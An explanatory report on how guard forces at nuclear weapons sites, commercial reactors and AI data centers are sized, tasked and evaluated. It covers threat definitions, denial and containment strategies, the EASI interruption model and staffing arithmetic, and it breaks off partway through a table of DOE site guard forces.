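# Guard forces at high-value sites: sizing, arming, vetting and testing them, from nuclear weapons plants to AI data centers

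## What a guard force does, and the terms used to describe it

A guard force is the people who protect a site in person. They control who enters, watch for intruders and confront anyone who tries to steal or destroy what the site holds. Most guard forces protect ordinary property, and they mostly check badges and call the police. A few protect things whose loss a government would treat as a national emergency, such as plutonium in a form usable in a bomb, or an operating nuclear reactor. Guards at those sites may carry rifles, hold security clearances and train against mock attackers. The US Department of Energy (DOE), which owns the country's nuclear weapons plants, calls such a group a protective force. The term covers the armed and unarmed guards, their supervisors and their command post.

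In the past few years, researchers have begun to ask whether the data centers that hold the most advanced AI models need similar protection. Nuclear sites have decades of published rules, audits and exercises, while AI data centers have very little, so most public knowledge about guarding very high-value sites, and the vocabulary for it, comes from the nuclear side.

### Detection, delay and response

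Security engineers divide the protection of a site into three functions, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets out in its design handbook for nuclear facilities. The first is detection, which begins when a sensor trips, a gate check finds an unauthorized person, or a guard reports something odd. It is complete only when someone has investigated the cause and judged the threat to be real. Sandia National Laboratories (2024), a US nuclear weapons laboratory, puts this as "no assessment = no detection", meaning that an alarm nobody has checked does not count as detection.

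Delay is the time added to an attacker's task after detection, mostly by walls, doors and vaults, though guards can add some. Response is what the guards then do. They must interrupt the attackers, which means getting enough trained and equipped guards to the right place in time, and neutralize them, which means killing or capturing them or making them give up.

An example with invented numbers shows how the functions depend on each other. Suppose an attacker needs twelve minutes to get from the fence to the asset and take it. The guards' response time, from an alarm until they are in position, is six minutes. The only working sensor is on the vault.

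Minute 0, fence → minute 4, building door → minute 9, vault and first alarm → minute 12, asset gone → minute 15, guards in position

The guards in this example responded as fast as their plan required, but they arrived three minutes after the attacker had finished and could only record the loss. If the building door had a sensor, the alarm would come at minute 4 and the same guards would be in position at minute 10, with two minutes to spare.

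Sandia's *Physical Protection System Design* (Aragon, 2013) illustrates three ways to lose this race: late detection, too little delay and a slow response. Even with the sensor on the door, the guards would come too late if the walls beyond it held the attacker for five minutes instead of eight, or if the guards took nine minutes instead of six. Aragon calls the last point on the attacker's path where an alarm still leaves the guards enough time the critical detection point. In the example, it is the building door. A sensor further in may still help investigators, but its alarm would come too late to save the asset.

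The position of a barrier therefore matters as much as its strength. Extra steel at the vault that delayed the attacker by four more minutes would make even the first, badly designed layout work, because the attacker would finish at minute 16 and the guards would arrive at minute 15. A gate on the approach road that delayed the attacker by ten minutes would not help the guards if no sensor or person watched it, because only delay after the first detection gives them more time to respond.

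Security planners still use this scheme. The security group at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026), a DOE site in California, presents its approach under the heading "Detect, Delay, Respond". Planners also estimate the probability that guards will arrive in time and the probability that they will then win, and use these estimates to work out how many guards a site needs.

Guards may also deter attacks. The IAEA lists visible patrols, random searches and guard towers among the measures that might do so, but warns that the absence of attacks doesn't prove that a site deters them. It doesn't prove that a guard force is good either, because attacks on the best-protected sites are so rare that a good force and a bad one can both have none on record. Telling them apart requires testing.

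### The people in a protective force

The IAEA's *Nuclear Security Glossary* (2020) defines a guard as someone responsible for patrolling, monitoring, assessing alarms, escorting people, controlling access or making the initial response. Response forces are people, on or off the site, with the weapons, equipment and training to counter a theft or an act of sabotage. Americans tend to call the on-site members of both groups guards and distinguish them by role.

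Access-control officers, who are often unarmed, check identities, search bags and vehicles, escort visitors and walk patrols. They contribute mostly to detection, as they are the people most likely to notice a borrowed badge or a propped-open door. At most commercial sites they are the whole guard force.

When an alarm turns out to be real, armed responders go to positions the site chose in advance, keep in contact with each other and fight if they must. Some are already at fixed positions, and others wait in vehicles or ready rooms. A post is a single guard position, armed or unarmed, and staffing one around the clock takes about five employees.

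Tactical teams are armed responders who train to maneuver as a unit, including into a building that attackers already hold. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, DOE sought to turn the guards at its most sensitive sites into a "Tactical Response Force" with training and capabilities similar to those of the US military, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Nuclear Security* (2010).

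The command post connects all of them. At a nuclear site, its core is the room that receives sensor signals and camera pictures, which the IAEA calls the central alarm station. Operators there decide whether an alarm is real, and they direct the guards and call outside forces over secure links. In a fight, a tactical commander may also follow each responder's position on a screen. Detection is incomplete until someone has assessed the alarm, so a site whose alarm station stops working can lose its response as well as its cameras. The IAEA therefore recommends duplicate communication paths.

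### Theft, sabotage and insiders

Nuclear planners worry about two acts, theft and sabotage. Theft, which the IAEA calls "unauthorized removal", means taking the asset away. Sabotage means deliberately damaging the asset or the site, and the nuclear definition limits it to acts that could endanger people through radiation. Guards have another chance to stop a thief who has reached the material, because the thief still has to leave with it, but a saboteur may need only to reach the target.

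These definitions are narrower than the everyday words. The IAEA's *Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* addresses the theft of material to build a nuclear explosive. It acknowledges that a state may want to protect a site for other reasons, such as its economic importance, but offers no guidance for that case. The terms therefore need some adapting for a data center, where theft usually means copying data or carrying off equipment, and sabotage means wrecking the machines or their power and cooling. The harm comes from what someone can do with the stolen data or from the loss of the service, rather than from a release of radiation.

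An insider is a person with authorized access to a site, or to sensitive information about it, who could commit either act or help an outsider do so. The word implies no bad intent. Every employee and every guard is an insider. The IAEA calls someone who uses that position to do harm an insider adversary.

Insiders have three advantages over an intruder: access to the site, authority over other people, and knowledge of how the protection works. The IAEA's example of authority is a guard supervisor who can tell a guard to ignore the rule that vehicles must be searched. Insiders are also the hardest case for the timeline above, because a person with a valid badge meets little delay and may set off no alarm. Even a fast, well-armed response can then be useless, so sites rely on other measures, such as vetting, rules that require two people to be present, and limits on what any one person can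 do.

A state or an operator records its assumptions about these insiders and outsiders in a design basis threat, the official description of the attackers a site must be able to defeat.

### Four settings

The strictest protection in the United States is for Category I material, which is weapons-grade nuclear material in the forms and quantities that matter most. DOE owns the sites that hold it for the weapons program, and private contractors guard them. GAO reported in 2010 that the guard contracts were separate at each site.

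A different agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), licenses commercial nuclear power plants and sets their security rules. The license holder must provide an armed force on site, and either employs the guards itself or hires a security company. Fresh fuel for these reactors is too weakly enriched for a bomb, so the rules concentrate on sabotage.

The United Kingdom chose a third arrangement for its civil nuclear sites, which include power stations and the plutonium stores at Sellafield in northwest England. A dedicated police force, the Civil Nuclear Constabulary, supplies armed officers at the sites that need them, and site operators provide their own unarmed guards.

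Commercial data centers have no equivalent regime. The operator generally hires a private company whose guards control access and patrol, usually without firearms. According to *Data centre physical perimeter and building risks for owners*, guidance from the UK's National Protective Security Authority, the operator is responsible for site security in most business models. A company that runs a data center for its own use sets the level of security from its own risk assessment. At other data centers, the level should meet customers' expectations and help attract new customers. How strong an attacker the guards must be able to beat is largely a commercial decision, whereas a state decides this for nuclear sites.

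The same authority also recommends different designs for forcible attack and espionage. For a forcible attack, it gives the usual advice to deter, detect, and delay attackers long enough for a response to arrive. For espionage, it drops delay and recommends barriers, access control and detection as close to the asset as possible, because a spy usually needs to go unnoticed, whereas a raider only needs to finish before the guards come. The second design also gives some protection against insiders, and it suits an asset that a thief can copy while leaving the original in place.

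### Model weights and the SL scale

Model weights are such an asset. They are the enormous quantity of numbers in a large AI model that hold what it has learned. The developer adjusts them step by step while running huge amounts of data through the model. The finished weights are stored as files, which run to terabytes for a frontier model, meaning one that matches or exceeds the most capable of its day.

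Theft of a model's weights matters because they cost far more to produce than to use. RAND (2024), a US research organization, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running such a model, at that time, at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. Someone who copies the weights needs only computing hardware and the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, to use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. If the model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, the theft endangers the public as well as harming the company. The owner also cannot get the copy back. According to RAND, a leading model had already leaked irretrievably once by 2024, and arguably twice.

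Weights are also easier to protect physically than the rest of an AI company's knowledge. Design know-how is spread over code, documents and people's memories, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a brief conversation can give some of it away. The same study notes that weights "can be centralized and secured", so a guard can be posted outside the room that holds them.

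Guards nevertheless address only some of the threats. Of the 38 ways to steal weights that RAND listed in 2024, seven involve unauthorized physical access, from planting a small device to an armed break-in or a military takeover. The other 31 include software flaws, stolen passwords, bribery and tampering with suppliers' products, and RAND stresses that strength against one kind of attack does not make up for weakness against another. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 three US agencies warned that six Chinese AI firms had used distillation on a large scale against American models. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. It works through the same interface that paying customers use, so it requires no access to the building.

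RAND's scale of security levels, SL1 to SL5, ranks a system by the strongest attacker it can probably stop. An SL1 system can likely stop amateurs, and an SL2 system can likely stop professionals who make moderate or untargeted attempts. SL3 adds criminal syndicates and insiders, and SL4 adds most standard operations by leading state hacking groups. SL5 adds the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority, but RAND says only that a system at this level "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" them, not that it "can likely thwart" them. Each level includes every measure from the levels below it, and the demands on guards grow from SL2 upward.

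The scale covers only the theft, copying or imitation of weights, so a data center could rank high on it and still be easy to sabotage. It also does not grade a building or its guard force separately. It rests on expert judgment, which RAND gathered by interviewing about thirty specialists and reconciling their views. The specialists largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

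## Choosing the threat to plan for and the outcome to prevent

RAND's scale ranks defenses by the attackers they can stop, but a company still has to choose which attackers to prepare for. At US nuclear sites the government makes that choice and records it in the design basis threat, which describes the attackers' number, weapons, training and inside help. The government also decides what the guards must prevent. Keeping intruders from touching a bomb component requires a different plan from keeping them from leaving with it. A site needs both decisions before it can work out how many guards to hire.

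### How a government writes a design basis threat

DOE traditionally starts from the Postulated Threat, an intelligence assessment led by the Defense Intelligence Agency with contributions from other agencies' security offices. It estimates how many people might attack a nuclear weapons site and by what means. DOE's security office then drafts the design basis threat, which covers terrorists, criminals, spies, violent activists and disgruntled employees. Terrorists are usually the hardest to defend against, and planners routinely assume that an insider helps them.

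DOE's program and field offices comment on the draft and pass it to the contractors who run the sites for their comments, so the companies that must defend against the threat help define it. The Deputy Secretary of Energy signed the 2003 version after 21 months of this review. In April 2004, GAO blamed the delay on a late intelligence assessment and a slow review process. It also found that officials at all levels thought money had played a large role in the debate over how many attackers to plan for. Some called the result the "funding basis threat", meaning the largest threat that DOE could afford.

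After the signing, DOE issues a companion list of the weapons and tactics the attackers might use. Each site then assesses its defenses against those attackers using expert judgment, computer models and mock attacks. It records the results in a classified plan, which also states how much risk DOE and the contractor are willing to accept.

DOE classifies the threat document as Secret and publishes little beyond its title, its dates and the order it replaced. DOE (2024) lists a second, "controlled unclassified" version of the latest order, but DOE withholds that too. The public therefore learns about the attackers DOE plans for mostly from leaks and from GAO, which has read the classified versions and compares them in words such as "larger" and "smaller".

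For commercial plants, the NRC publishes a general description of the attackers to plan for, which it says has been in the regulations since 1979. eCFR's *Purpose and scope* (10 CFR 73.1) describes one threat of radiological sabotage and another of theft. The attackers have military skills and are willing to die. They may carry automatic weapons and explosives, have help from an insider, and use vehicle bombs or a cyberattack. The section doesn't give the number of attackers, and the NRC keeps such details in restricted guidance.

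Power reactors generally have to meet only the sabotage threat, while fuel facilities with Category I material have to meet both the sabotage and theft threats (NRC, 2007). The NRC last revised the rule as a whole in 2007. The agency's five commissioners approve such changes after public comment, and in 2005 Congress gave them twelve factors to consider. The public can therefore debate the kinds of attack a plant should survive, but it lacks the information to debate how many attackers the plant should expect.

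### How DOE's threat changed

Before September 11, 2001, DOE used the same number of attackers for every site with Category I material, and took that number straight from the intelligence assessment. In 2003 DOE raised the number and began requiring sites with complete nuclear weapons or test devices to be able to defeat a substantially larger group than sites with only the material. Even the larger group was only about as large as the low end of the new intelligence estimate. The smaller group was about the size DOE had planned for in the early 1980s.

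DOE's security office gave three reasons for departing from the estimate. It believed the estimate applied only to sites with finished weapons or test devices. It saw the higher numbers as a worldwide worst case over ten years, whereas DOE was planning five years ahead for sites in the United States, where terrorists would find it harder to operate. It also regarded the estimate as a reference guide that DOE did not have to follow. GAO replied that the new estimate covered nuclear material as well as weapons and, unlike the previous one, did not distinguish between attacks at home and abroad. GAO added that DOE had adopted the previous estimate's number exactly.

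The split itself was also controversial. DOE reasoned that a finished weapon would attract a more ambitious attack. Its own oversight office objected that attackers at some of the other sites might be able to assemble and set off an improvised nuclear device on the spot, so the worst outcome there was also a nuclear explosion. Other officials at DOE and the Department of Defense thought a threat document should not adjust the number of terrorists to the target at all. The second objection seems right on method. Giving a site less protection because its loss would matter less is a decision to accept risk, and DOE could already record that decision in the site's security plan. Building it into the assumed number of attackers makes it look like an estimate of the enemy.

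DOE raised the threat again in October 2004 and gave the sites until October 2008 to comply. According to GAO, it was responding to GAO's recommendations, criticism from Congress and a new review of intelligence. DOE issued another version in November 2005. In 2008, George Lobsenz reported in *Defense Daily* a claim by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, that this version cut the assumed number of attackers by 25 percent everywhere except the Pantex plant in Texas, which assembles warheads, and the office that transports weapons and material. The order is classified, so the figure rests on POGO's sources.

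In August 2008 DOE replaced the design basis threat with a "Graded Security Protection" policy. GAO found the two identical in concept, but the new policy generally assumed a smaller and less capable group of attackers. DOE's security chief had told Congress that March that the 2005 threat rested on "rather dated" intelligence, and that DOE should re-examine it before spending heavily to comply. POGO's *In the Midst of Nuclear Weapons Site Security Test Failures* (2008) reported that requirements would now vary between sites and fall at some, and POGO's staff thought the main motive was saving money. Both dated intelligence and cost may have driven the change. DOE set no deadline for the 2008 policy and told sites to keep meeting the 2003 version while they studied the new one, so after two increases and two cuts most sites were working to the 2003 standard again.

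DOE was also reducing the number of places it had to defend by removing nuclear material from some of them, the one response to a larger threat that needs no extra guards. It excused Lawrence Livermore from the 2005 requirements because the laboratory was due to lose its weapons-grade material by 2012. *Design Basis Threat*, from NNSA, the DOE agency that runs the weapons program, describes moving material into fewer places as key to cutting the cost of protection.

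DOE (2016) restored the old name in Order 470.3C, but the public record does not include a reason. Drones appear to have prompted the 2020 revision. Oak Ridge Today reported that DOE's inspector general had called for security controls based on current information about drones, and that DOE's draft reflected recent intelligence on them. The latest revision that DOE lists dates from February 2024. *Office of Security Policy Update* (Hojnacke 2023) described working groups drafting it at headquarters and at Pantex, so the people who run the sites still help define the threat.

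### The upper limit

Any threat a government defines will leave out some attacks. Under section 50.13 of the same Title 10, an applicant for a commercial reactor license need not provide design features or other measures against an attack by an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or another person. Read literally, that could excuse owners from defending against a foreign terrorist group as well as an army. The NRC nevertheless requires plants to defeat trained attackers who are willing to die, so in practice the threat described in section 73.1 determines how much a private owner must handle, and the government is responsible for the rest.

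DOE dealt with aircraft in a similar way in 2003. It treated them as flying bombs, relied on the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security to stop them, and expected sites to limit the damage through how they stored material and designed new buildings. GAO warned that some sites are so close to airports or flight routes that the military might have little chance to intercept a plane. Commercial reactors also relied partly on design. A 2009 NRC rule required an assessment of how new reactors would withstand an aircraft impact, but ANS's *NRC moves forward with sunset of aircraft impact assessment rule* (2026) reports that the agency is ending the rule.

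A 2026 attack on data centers was well beyond what a guard force could handle. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) reports that drones hit Amazon Web Services data centers in the Middle East in March, causing temporary outages. Iran then warned that other American technology companies could be next. Guards control doors, fences and the ground between them, so more guards or better rifles would not have given these sites an air defense, which is a job for a state. The owner can choose a safer location, spread its equipment over several sites and practice moving work between them, although Bloomberg Government found that companies have had few chances to practice this in real conditions.

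The limit excuses a site from defending against some means of attack, but a hostile state can also send a spy or recruit an employee, and the threat DOE plans for includes both spies and insiders. An AI company that fears that a foreign government will steal its model weights can reasonably leave missiles to the armed forces, but it still has to deal with spies.

### Denial, containment and recapture

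Once a site knows which attackers to plan for, it has to decide at what point guards must stop them. DOE's strictest strategy is denial of access, in which guards defeat the attackers before they touch the asset. Under denial of task, attackers may reach the asset, but guards must stop them before they finish what they came to do. Under containment, attackers may hold the asset for a while, but guards must stop them from leaving with it. Under recapture, guards fight to take it back. DOE pairs recapture with containment because contained attackers still hold the material.

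| Strategy | Asset it suits | Force it requires | How it fails | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of access | Material that attackers could quickly detonate or disperse where it is | Armed responders close to the asset at all hours, with early alarms | Attackers reach the asset before the guards are in position | Possibly only as the explosion or release itself |
| Denial of task | A complete weapon, or equipment that takes time to steal or wreck | Responders near enough to interrupt the work, with strong barriers at the asset | The work takes less time than planners assumed, or the guards arrive and lose | A missing weapon or wrecked equipment |
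| Containment | Material that does harm only after someone removes it | Guards who can close every exit, and searches of people and vehicles | Someone gets out with the material, by force or unnoticed | A pursuit outside the fence or, after a quiet theft, a shortfall at the next inventory |
| Recapture | An asset that attackers hold but have not yet used | A tactical team that can fight its way into a building | The attackers use the asset first or beat off the team | A standoff with the attackers in control |

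Containment can stop a thief, who still has to get away, but not a saboteur. Stolen plutonium would usually be made into a weapon later and somewhere else, but an improvised nuclear device could go off inside the building if attackers can assemble it there. DOE's manual therefore called for denial wherever unauthorized access would itself be an unacceptable risk. Containment is also poorly suited to protecting data that someone can copy and send out while the guards watch the doors.

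DOE restricts knowledge about improvised devices so tightly that, according to GAO, some cleanup sites had no information about their own risk. The 2003 policy set up a team to assess each site and left the Secretary of Energy to decide which ones had to move to denial.

Switching to denial is expensive. In October 2001 the Secretary had ordered every site to plan for denial, but the sites disagreed about what the word meant, and some estimated that full denial of access would cost them between $30 million and $200 million. They did not complete the change, but the requirement later became stricter. In 2004 GAO described the 2003 policy as allowing containment with recapture for material at sites with no concern about improvised devices. By 2010 GAO reported that most sites had to keep attackers from having time to complete a malevolent act with Category I material, and from touching a nuclear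 weapon at all. Recapture remained the fallback and was a main duty of the most highly trained officers, who made up 447 of the 2,339 unionized officers at six sites in 2008.

The invented site from the earlier timeline shows how the choice of strategy changes what a guard force must do. With a sensor on the building door, its guards are in position at minute 10. That is early enough for denial of task, because the attackers do not have the asset until minute 12, but too late for denial of access, because they reach the vault at minute 9. To deny access, the site would have to detect the attackers earlier, slow them down before the vault, or keep some responders permanently inside the building. If the attackers need another four minutes to get back to the fence, under containment the guards would have until minute 16. They could then come from much farther away, but they would have to cover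 every way out and also have a team that could go in.

If the site must plan for eight attackers instead of four, the same guards still arrive at minute 10, but there may be too few to win. DOE faced this problem when it planned for its larger 2004 threat. GAO interviewed 105 officers at five energy research and cleanup sites, and 85 thought their training would be inadequate against the larger group. Officials at those sites estimated that meeting the threat would cost an additional $384 million to $584 million. DOE proposed an "elite force", a plan that later became the Tactical Response Force.

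A regulator can also redefine the outcome that guards must prevent. Owners of commercial reactors now have to prevent significant damage to the reactor core and sabotage of spent fuel. NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposed rule published in June, would keep the design basis threat but replace that objective with a limit on radiation dose. Owners who adopted the new approach would list only the targets whose loss would lead irreversibly to a release above the limit. They would leave equipment off the list if the staff could still prevent such a release once the attackers were no longer interfering. A plant that could show, without counting on guards, alarms or operators, that it had no such targets would be exempt from most of the NRC's main rule on guarding reactors.

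The NRC argues that the new objective suits reactor designs without a conventional core, and that existing plants could carry on as they are. The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an advocacy group, counters in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that the rule would tolerate attacks with a larger release than the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. They disagree about how much of a safety margin guards should protect. Core damage comes before a large release, so if guards prevent it, the reactor building and emergency crews remain as backups. The proposal would let an owner count on those backups when deciding what guards must defend.

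## Working out how many guards a site needs

At the invented site with a sensor on its building door, the guards needed six minutes and the attackers eight, but those times were averages. Attackers may fumble with a lock, and guards may be at the far end of a patrol when the call comes. If the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 30 percent of each average, the guards at that site will arrive too late about one time in four. Planners therefore work with probabilities, and they judge the whole defense by multiplying two of them:

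System effectiveness = probability of interruption × probability of neutralization

A guard force's chance of stopping an attack depends on the chance that guards arrive in time and the chance that they then win. Adding guards mostly raises the chance of winning, but guards who arrive late don't get to fight, so the calculation starts with the chance that they arrive in time.

### The chance of arriving in time

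In the 1970s Sandia published a method for estimating interruption, called EASI (Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption). It was simple enough to run on a pocket calculator, and Bennett and Sasser (1978), in *EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators*, gave the derivation along with the keystrokes. Garcia's textbook *Design and Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* still carries the method, in nearly the same words, in an appendix titled *EASI Model*. With one sensor on the attackers' path, the formula is:

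P(I) = P(D) × P(C) × Φ( (T − R) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²) )

- P(I) is the probability of interruption.
- P(D) is the probability of detection, including the chance that someone judges the alarm correctly.
- P(C) is the probability of communication, meaning that the message reaches the responders.
- T is the average time the attackers still need when the sensor trips, and σ₁ is its standard deviation.
- R is the average response time, and σ₂ is its standard deviation.
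- Φ is the normal distribution function, which turns a margin, measured in standard deviations, into a probability. Φ(0) is 0.5, Φ(1) is about 0.84 and Φ(2) is about 0.98.

The guards are in time if the attackers' remaining time is longer than the response time. Bennett and Sasser treat the two times as independent and assume that both follow a normal bell curve, which is reasonable when each is the sum of many smaller steps. The difference between them then follows a bell curve too, and its standard deviation is the square root of the sum of the two variances (the squared standard deviations).

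Suppose a sensor detects attackers 90 percent of the time and the alarm reaches the responders 95 percent of the time. After the sensor trips, the attackers need another 360 seconds on average to finish, and the guards need 240 to arrive. Each time has a standard deviation of 30 percent of its average, or 108 and 72 seconds. Guards who arrive in time win 80 percent of their fights.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
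|---|---|---|
| Chance that the responders get an alarm | 0.9 × 0.95 | 0.855 |
| Combined spread of the two times | √(108² + 72²) | 130 seconds |
| Average margin, in standard deviations | (360 − 240) / 130 | 0.92 |
| Chance of arriving in time after an alarm | Φ(0.92) | 0.82 |
| Probability of interruption | 0.855 × 0.82 | 0.70 |
| System effectiveness | 0.70 × 0.8 | 0.56 |

No single figure in this case looks alarming, yet the site would stop only a little over half of such attacks.

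When a path has several sensors, as most do, EASI calculates for each one the chance that it is the first to raise an alarm and that the guards still arrive in time, then adds up the results. In one of Bennett and Sasser's examples, a saboteur crosses open ground under a camera, then breaks through an outer door and an inner door, each with a sensor. The camera detects the saboteur only 30 percent of the time, and each door sensor 97 percent of the time. The guards need four minutes to arrive, and the message gets through to them 90 percent of the time. The probability of interruption is only 0.35.

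The door sensors contribute little because they trip too late. The outer one leaves the guards 3.6 minutes, less than they need, while the camera leaves 7.6. If the camera's detection rate rises from 30 to 80 percent, the probability of interruption rises to 0.75. If the guards respond in two minutes with the camera still at 30 percent, it rises to 0.91, because the outer door sensor then trips early enough to be useful.

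A Sandia training exercise, *Path Analysis* (2011), has students make similar changes one after another at a fictional reactor. With a response time of 146 seconds, the probability of interruption is 0.54. It rises to 0.88 when the response time falls to 90 seconds, and to 0.99 when the students also add two minutes of delay at the target. Adding another fence sensor then leaves it at 0.99. None of these changes involves hiring guards, although a site might need more of them, in more places, to respond faster.

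### The chance of winning

EASI doesn't include the number of guards. Bennett and Sasser assumed a force at least strong enough to delay the attackers until help arrived, and wrote that its actual composition "must be determined by other means".

Planners usually work out the number of guards with a model of a gunfight. One such model, the Brief Adversary Threat Loss Estimator (BATLE), dates from 1980 and was made for the NRC, according to *Neutralization and System Effectiveness* (Paulus, 1988). Sandia later built it into a larger software package, ASSESS. An analyst enters up to 30 fighters on each side and describes each one by seven characteristics, such as weapon, posture and how much of the body is exposed while firing or reloading. The analyst also sets the range and can add reinforcements during the fight. The program calculates how each side's chance of having won changes over time.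 It can also plot the guards' chance of winning against the number of guards or attackers. A planner can take the number of attackers from the design basis threat, then add guards until their chance of winning is high enough.

The number of guards on duty can be much higher than the number able to fight when an attack begins. *The ASSESS Neutralization Analysis Module* (Paulus, Jordan and colleagues, 1989) gives the example of a fictional site with 14 guards on duty and six attackers. Three guards have orders to stay at their posts. Of the other 11, only four are in position 90 seconds after the alarm, and one of those is in a tower with no line of fire. Two more arrive at 150 seconds and a team of five at 270. If the fight starts at 90 seconds, the guards have about a 5 percent chance of winning. In the model, the fight ends after 35 seconds, before the first reinforcements arrive.

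Paulus and colleagues suggested running the case again with the fight starting at 270 seconds, when everyone is in place. More guards would then fight at once, but the response time would rise from 90 to 270 seconds, which would lower the probability of interruption. An analyst who used the early time for interruption and the full force for neutralization would overrate the site's security. Response time therefore has to include the time it takes for enough guards to get into position to stop the attackers.

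Sandia compared the model's predictions with the results of police shootings and small military engagements, and a 1991 conference paper, *Comparison of ASSESS neutralization module results with actual small force engagement outcomes*, reported a "surprising correlation". This suggests that the model gives sensible results for small gunfights when the inputs are right. Analysts can find out after a real fight how many people took part, what weapons they had and how exposed they were, but a planner has to assume all of this about a future raid. A police shooting may also be a poor guide to a raid on a vault.

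More detailed simulations put individual fighters on a map of the site. The *Report on Project Action Sheet PP05 task 3* (2013), from a joint project between Sandia and a South Korean nuclear institute, compared BATLE with a simple spreadsheet and demonstrated a commercial tactical simulation. An analyst can run such a simulation many times and use the share of fights the guards win as the probability of neutralization. If they win 80 of 100 runs, chance leaves a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. More runs shrink that margin, but they can't correct a wrong assumption about how well people shoot under fire. Military analysts also have trouble checking such assumptions, because past battles, field trials and expert opinion each give only partial evidence about combat. Mock attacks at the site supply some of the missing evidence.

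### What more guards can add

In the worked case, if more guards raise the probability of neutralization from 0.8 to 0.95, effectiveness rises from 0.56 to 0.67. Even guards who won every fight would raise it only to 0.70, because in the other 30 percent of attacks they get no alarm or arrive too late. Cutting the response time from 240 to 180 seconds, with the probability of neutralization still at 0.8, would raise effectiveness to 0.64. Doing both would raise it to 0.76. Which to do first depends on what guards and barriers cost, but a site with a low probability of interruption should improve detection, delay or response time before it adds guards to the same distant guardroom.

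The formula doesn't tell a site what score is good enough. DOE and its contractors settle that in each site's security plan.

### What the calculation leaves out

A result such as 0.56 looks more precise than it is. Sensor tests and timed drills can supply some of the inputs, but others are guesses, and Bennett and Sasser make the user responsible for checking that the numbers match the real site. Modest errors in the inputs can together change the result substantially. If the sensor in the worked case detects 70 percent of attackers instead of 90, and the guards need 300 seconds instead of 240, effectiveness falls from 0.56 to 0.35. The method is more trustworthy for comparing two changes to the same site than for certifying that a site is safe.

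Treating failures as independent can also make a site look better protected than it is. In Bennett and Sasser's example with the two-minute response, the probability of interruption was 0.91, although the message gets through only 90 percent of the time. The result is higher because EASI assumes a new, independent attempt to send the message at every sensor. If a failed radio link stays down, the probability can't exceed 0.90. A cyberattack could cause the same kind of shared failure by disabling sensors, cameras and radios together. Gordon and Wyss (2005), at Sandia, examined two methods for including the computers that run a site's security equipment in the effectiveness calculation.

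EASI scores one path at a time, but a site is only as strong as the weakest path attackers can find. A site can score 0.99 at the front gate and still have a neglected loading dock. Bennett and Sasser tell users to repeat the calculation for other paths and look for unacceptable results. Attackers' choice of target may also depend on the defenses. Effectiveness is the chance of stopping an attack that has already begun, so a yearly risk figure would also require the chance of an attack that year, multiplied by the chance of failure. Wyss (2022), in *Risk Informed Management of Enterprise Security (RIMES)*, argues that this calculation is possible but probably not useful for managing risk, partly because the probability of attack has hidden dependencies.

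Inside help reduces the calculated effectiveness the most. If an insider lets the attackers past the sensor and detection in the worked case falls from 0.9 to 0.1, effectiveness drops to about 0.06. Guards who won every fight would raise it only to 0.08. Hiring more guards would therefore barely help, and the better response is to improve vetting and the two-person rule.

### From posts to people

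Once a site knows how many guards it needs on duty, it has to work out how many to employ. A round-the-clock post must be staffed for 8,760 hours a year. A 40-hour week adds up to 2,080 hours a year, but after leave, sickness and training, an officer spends about 1,700 of them on post. Dividing 8,760 by 1,700 gives 5.15 officers per post, so ten round-the-clock posts need about 52. A gate that is open for ten hours each weekday needs about one and a half officers.

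The headcount depends heavily on the figure of 1,700 hours. If officers work 1,500 hours on post, because they train more or fall ill more often, ten posts need about 58 people. At 1,900 hours they need about 46. DOE's Tactical Response Force plan called for spare shifts so that officers could train together as units, which raises the headcount without adding a post. Overtime lowers the headcount. GAO reported that DOE's guards worked large amounts of it after the 2001 attacks, at the risk of fatigue and lost training. An NNSA official told GAO that nobody could estimate the cost of a federal guard force without first choosing between the same number of officers on heavy overtime and a larger number working less overtime.

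The fictional site with 14 guards on duty would need about 72 officers on its payroll. In the example, only three guards could fire at the attackers when the fight began.

### The legal minimum and real forces

Under section 73.55 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the NRC requires the owner of a commercial nuclear plant to work out how many armed responders its strategy needs and record the number, which must be at least ten, in its security plan. These responders must be available at all times inside the protected area, the fenced zone around the plant's most important buildings, and may not have other duties that could interfere with the response. The owner may strengthen them with other armed officers and must have a way to bring the force back up to the planned number if it falls short.

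Keeping ten responders on duty therefore takes about 52 people. The same section requires two alarm stations, each staffed at all hours by an operator with no conflicting duties. That brings the total to 12 posts and about 62 people, not counting gate staff, patrols or supervisors.

The owner must still calculate how many responders the plant needs, because it must be able to defeat the design basis threat as well as meet the minimum. If that takes 15 responders, the plant must have 15. Since the number of attackers is secret, outsiders can't tell whether ten responders are more than enough or too few.

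The NRC's June 2026 proposal would move its security rules from fixed requirements toward performance criteria. The agency took comments until July 27. It had not finished the rule by late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a reactor design rule as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the same executive order.

DOE sites employ far more guards than the reactor minimum implies. GAO published the sizes of six sites and of their unionized guard forces as of September 30, 2008. The special response officers make up the recapture teams.

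| Site | Unionized officers | Special response officers | Protected area (acres) | Whole site (square miles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pantex, Texas | 533 | 67 | 389 | 25 |
| Y-12, Tennessee | 509 | 89 | 154 | 1 |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | 490 | 99 | 16 | 310 |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico | 350 | 92 | 45 | 36 |
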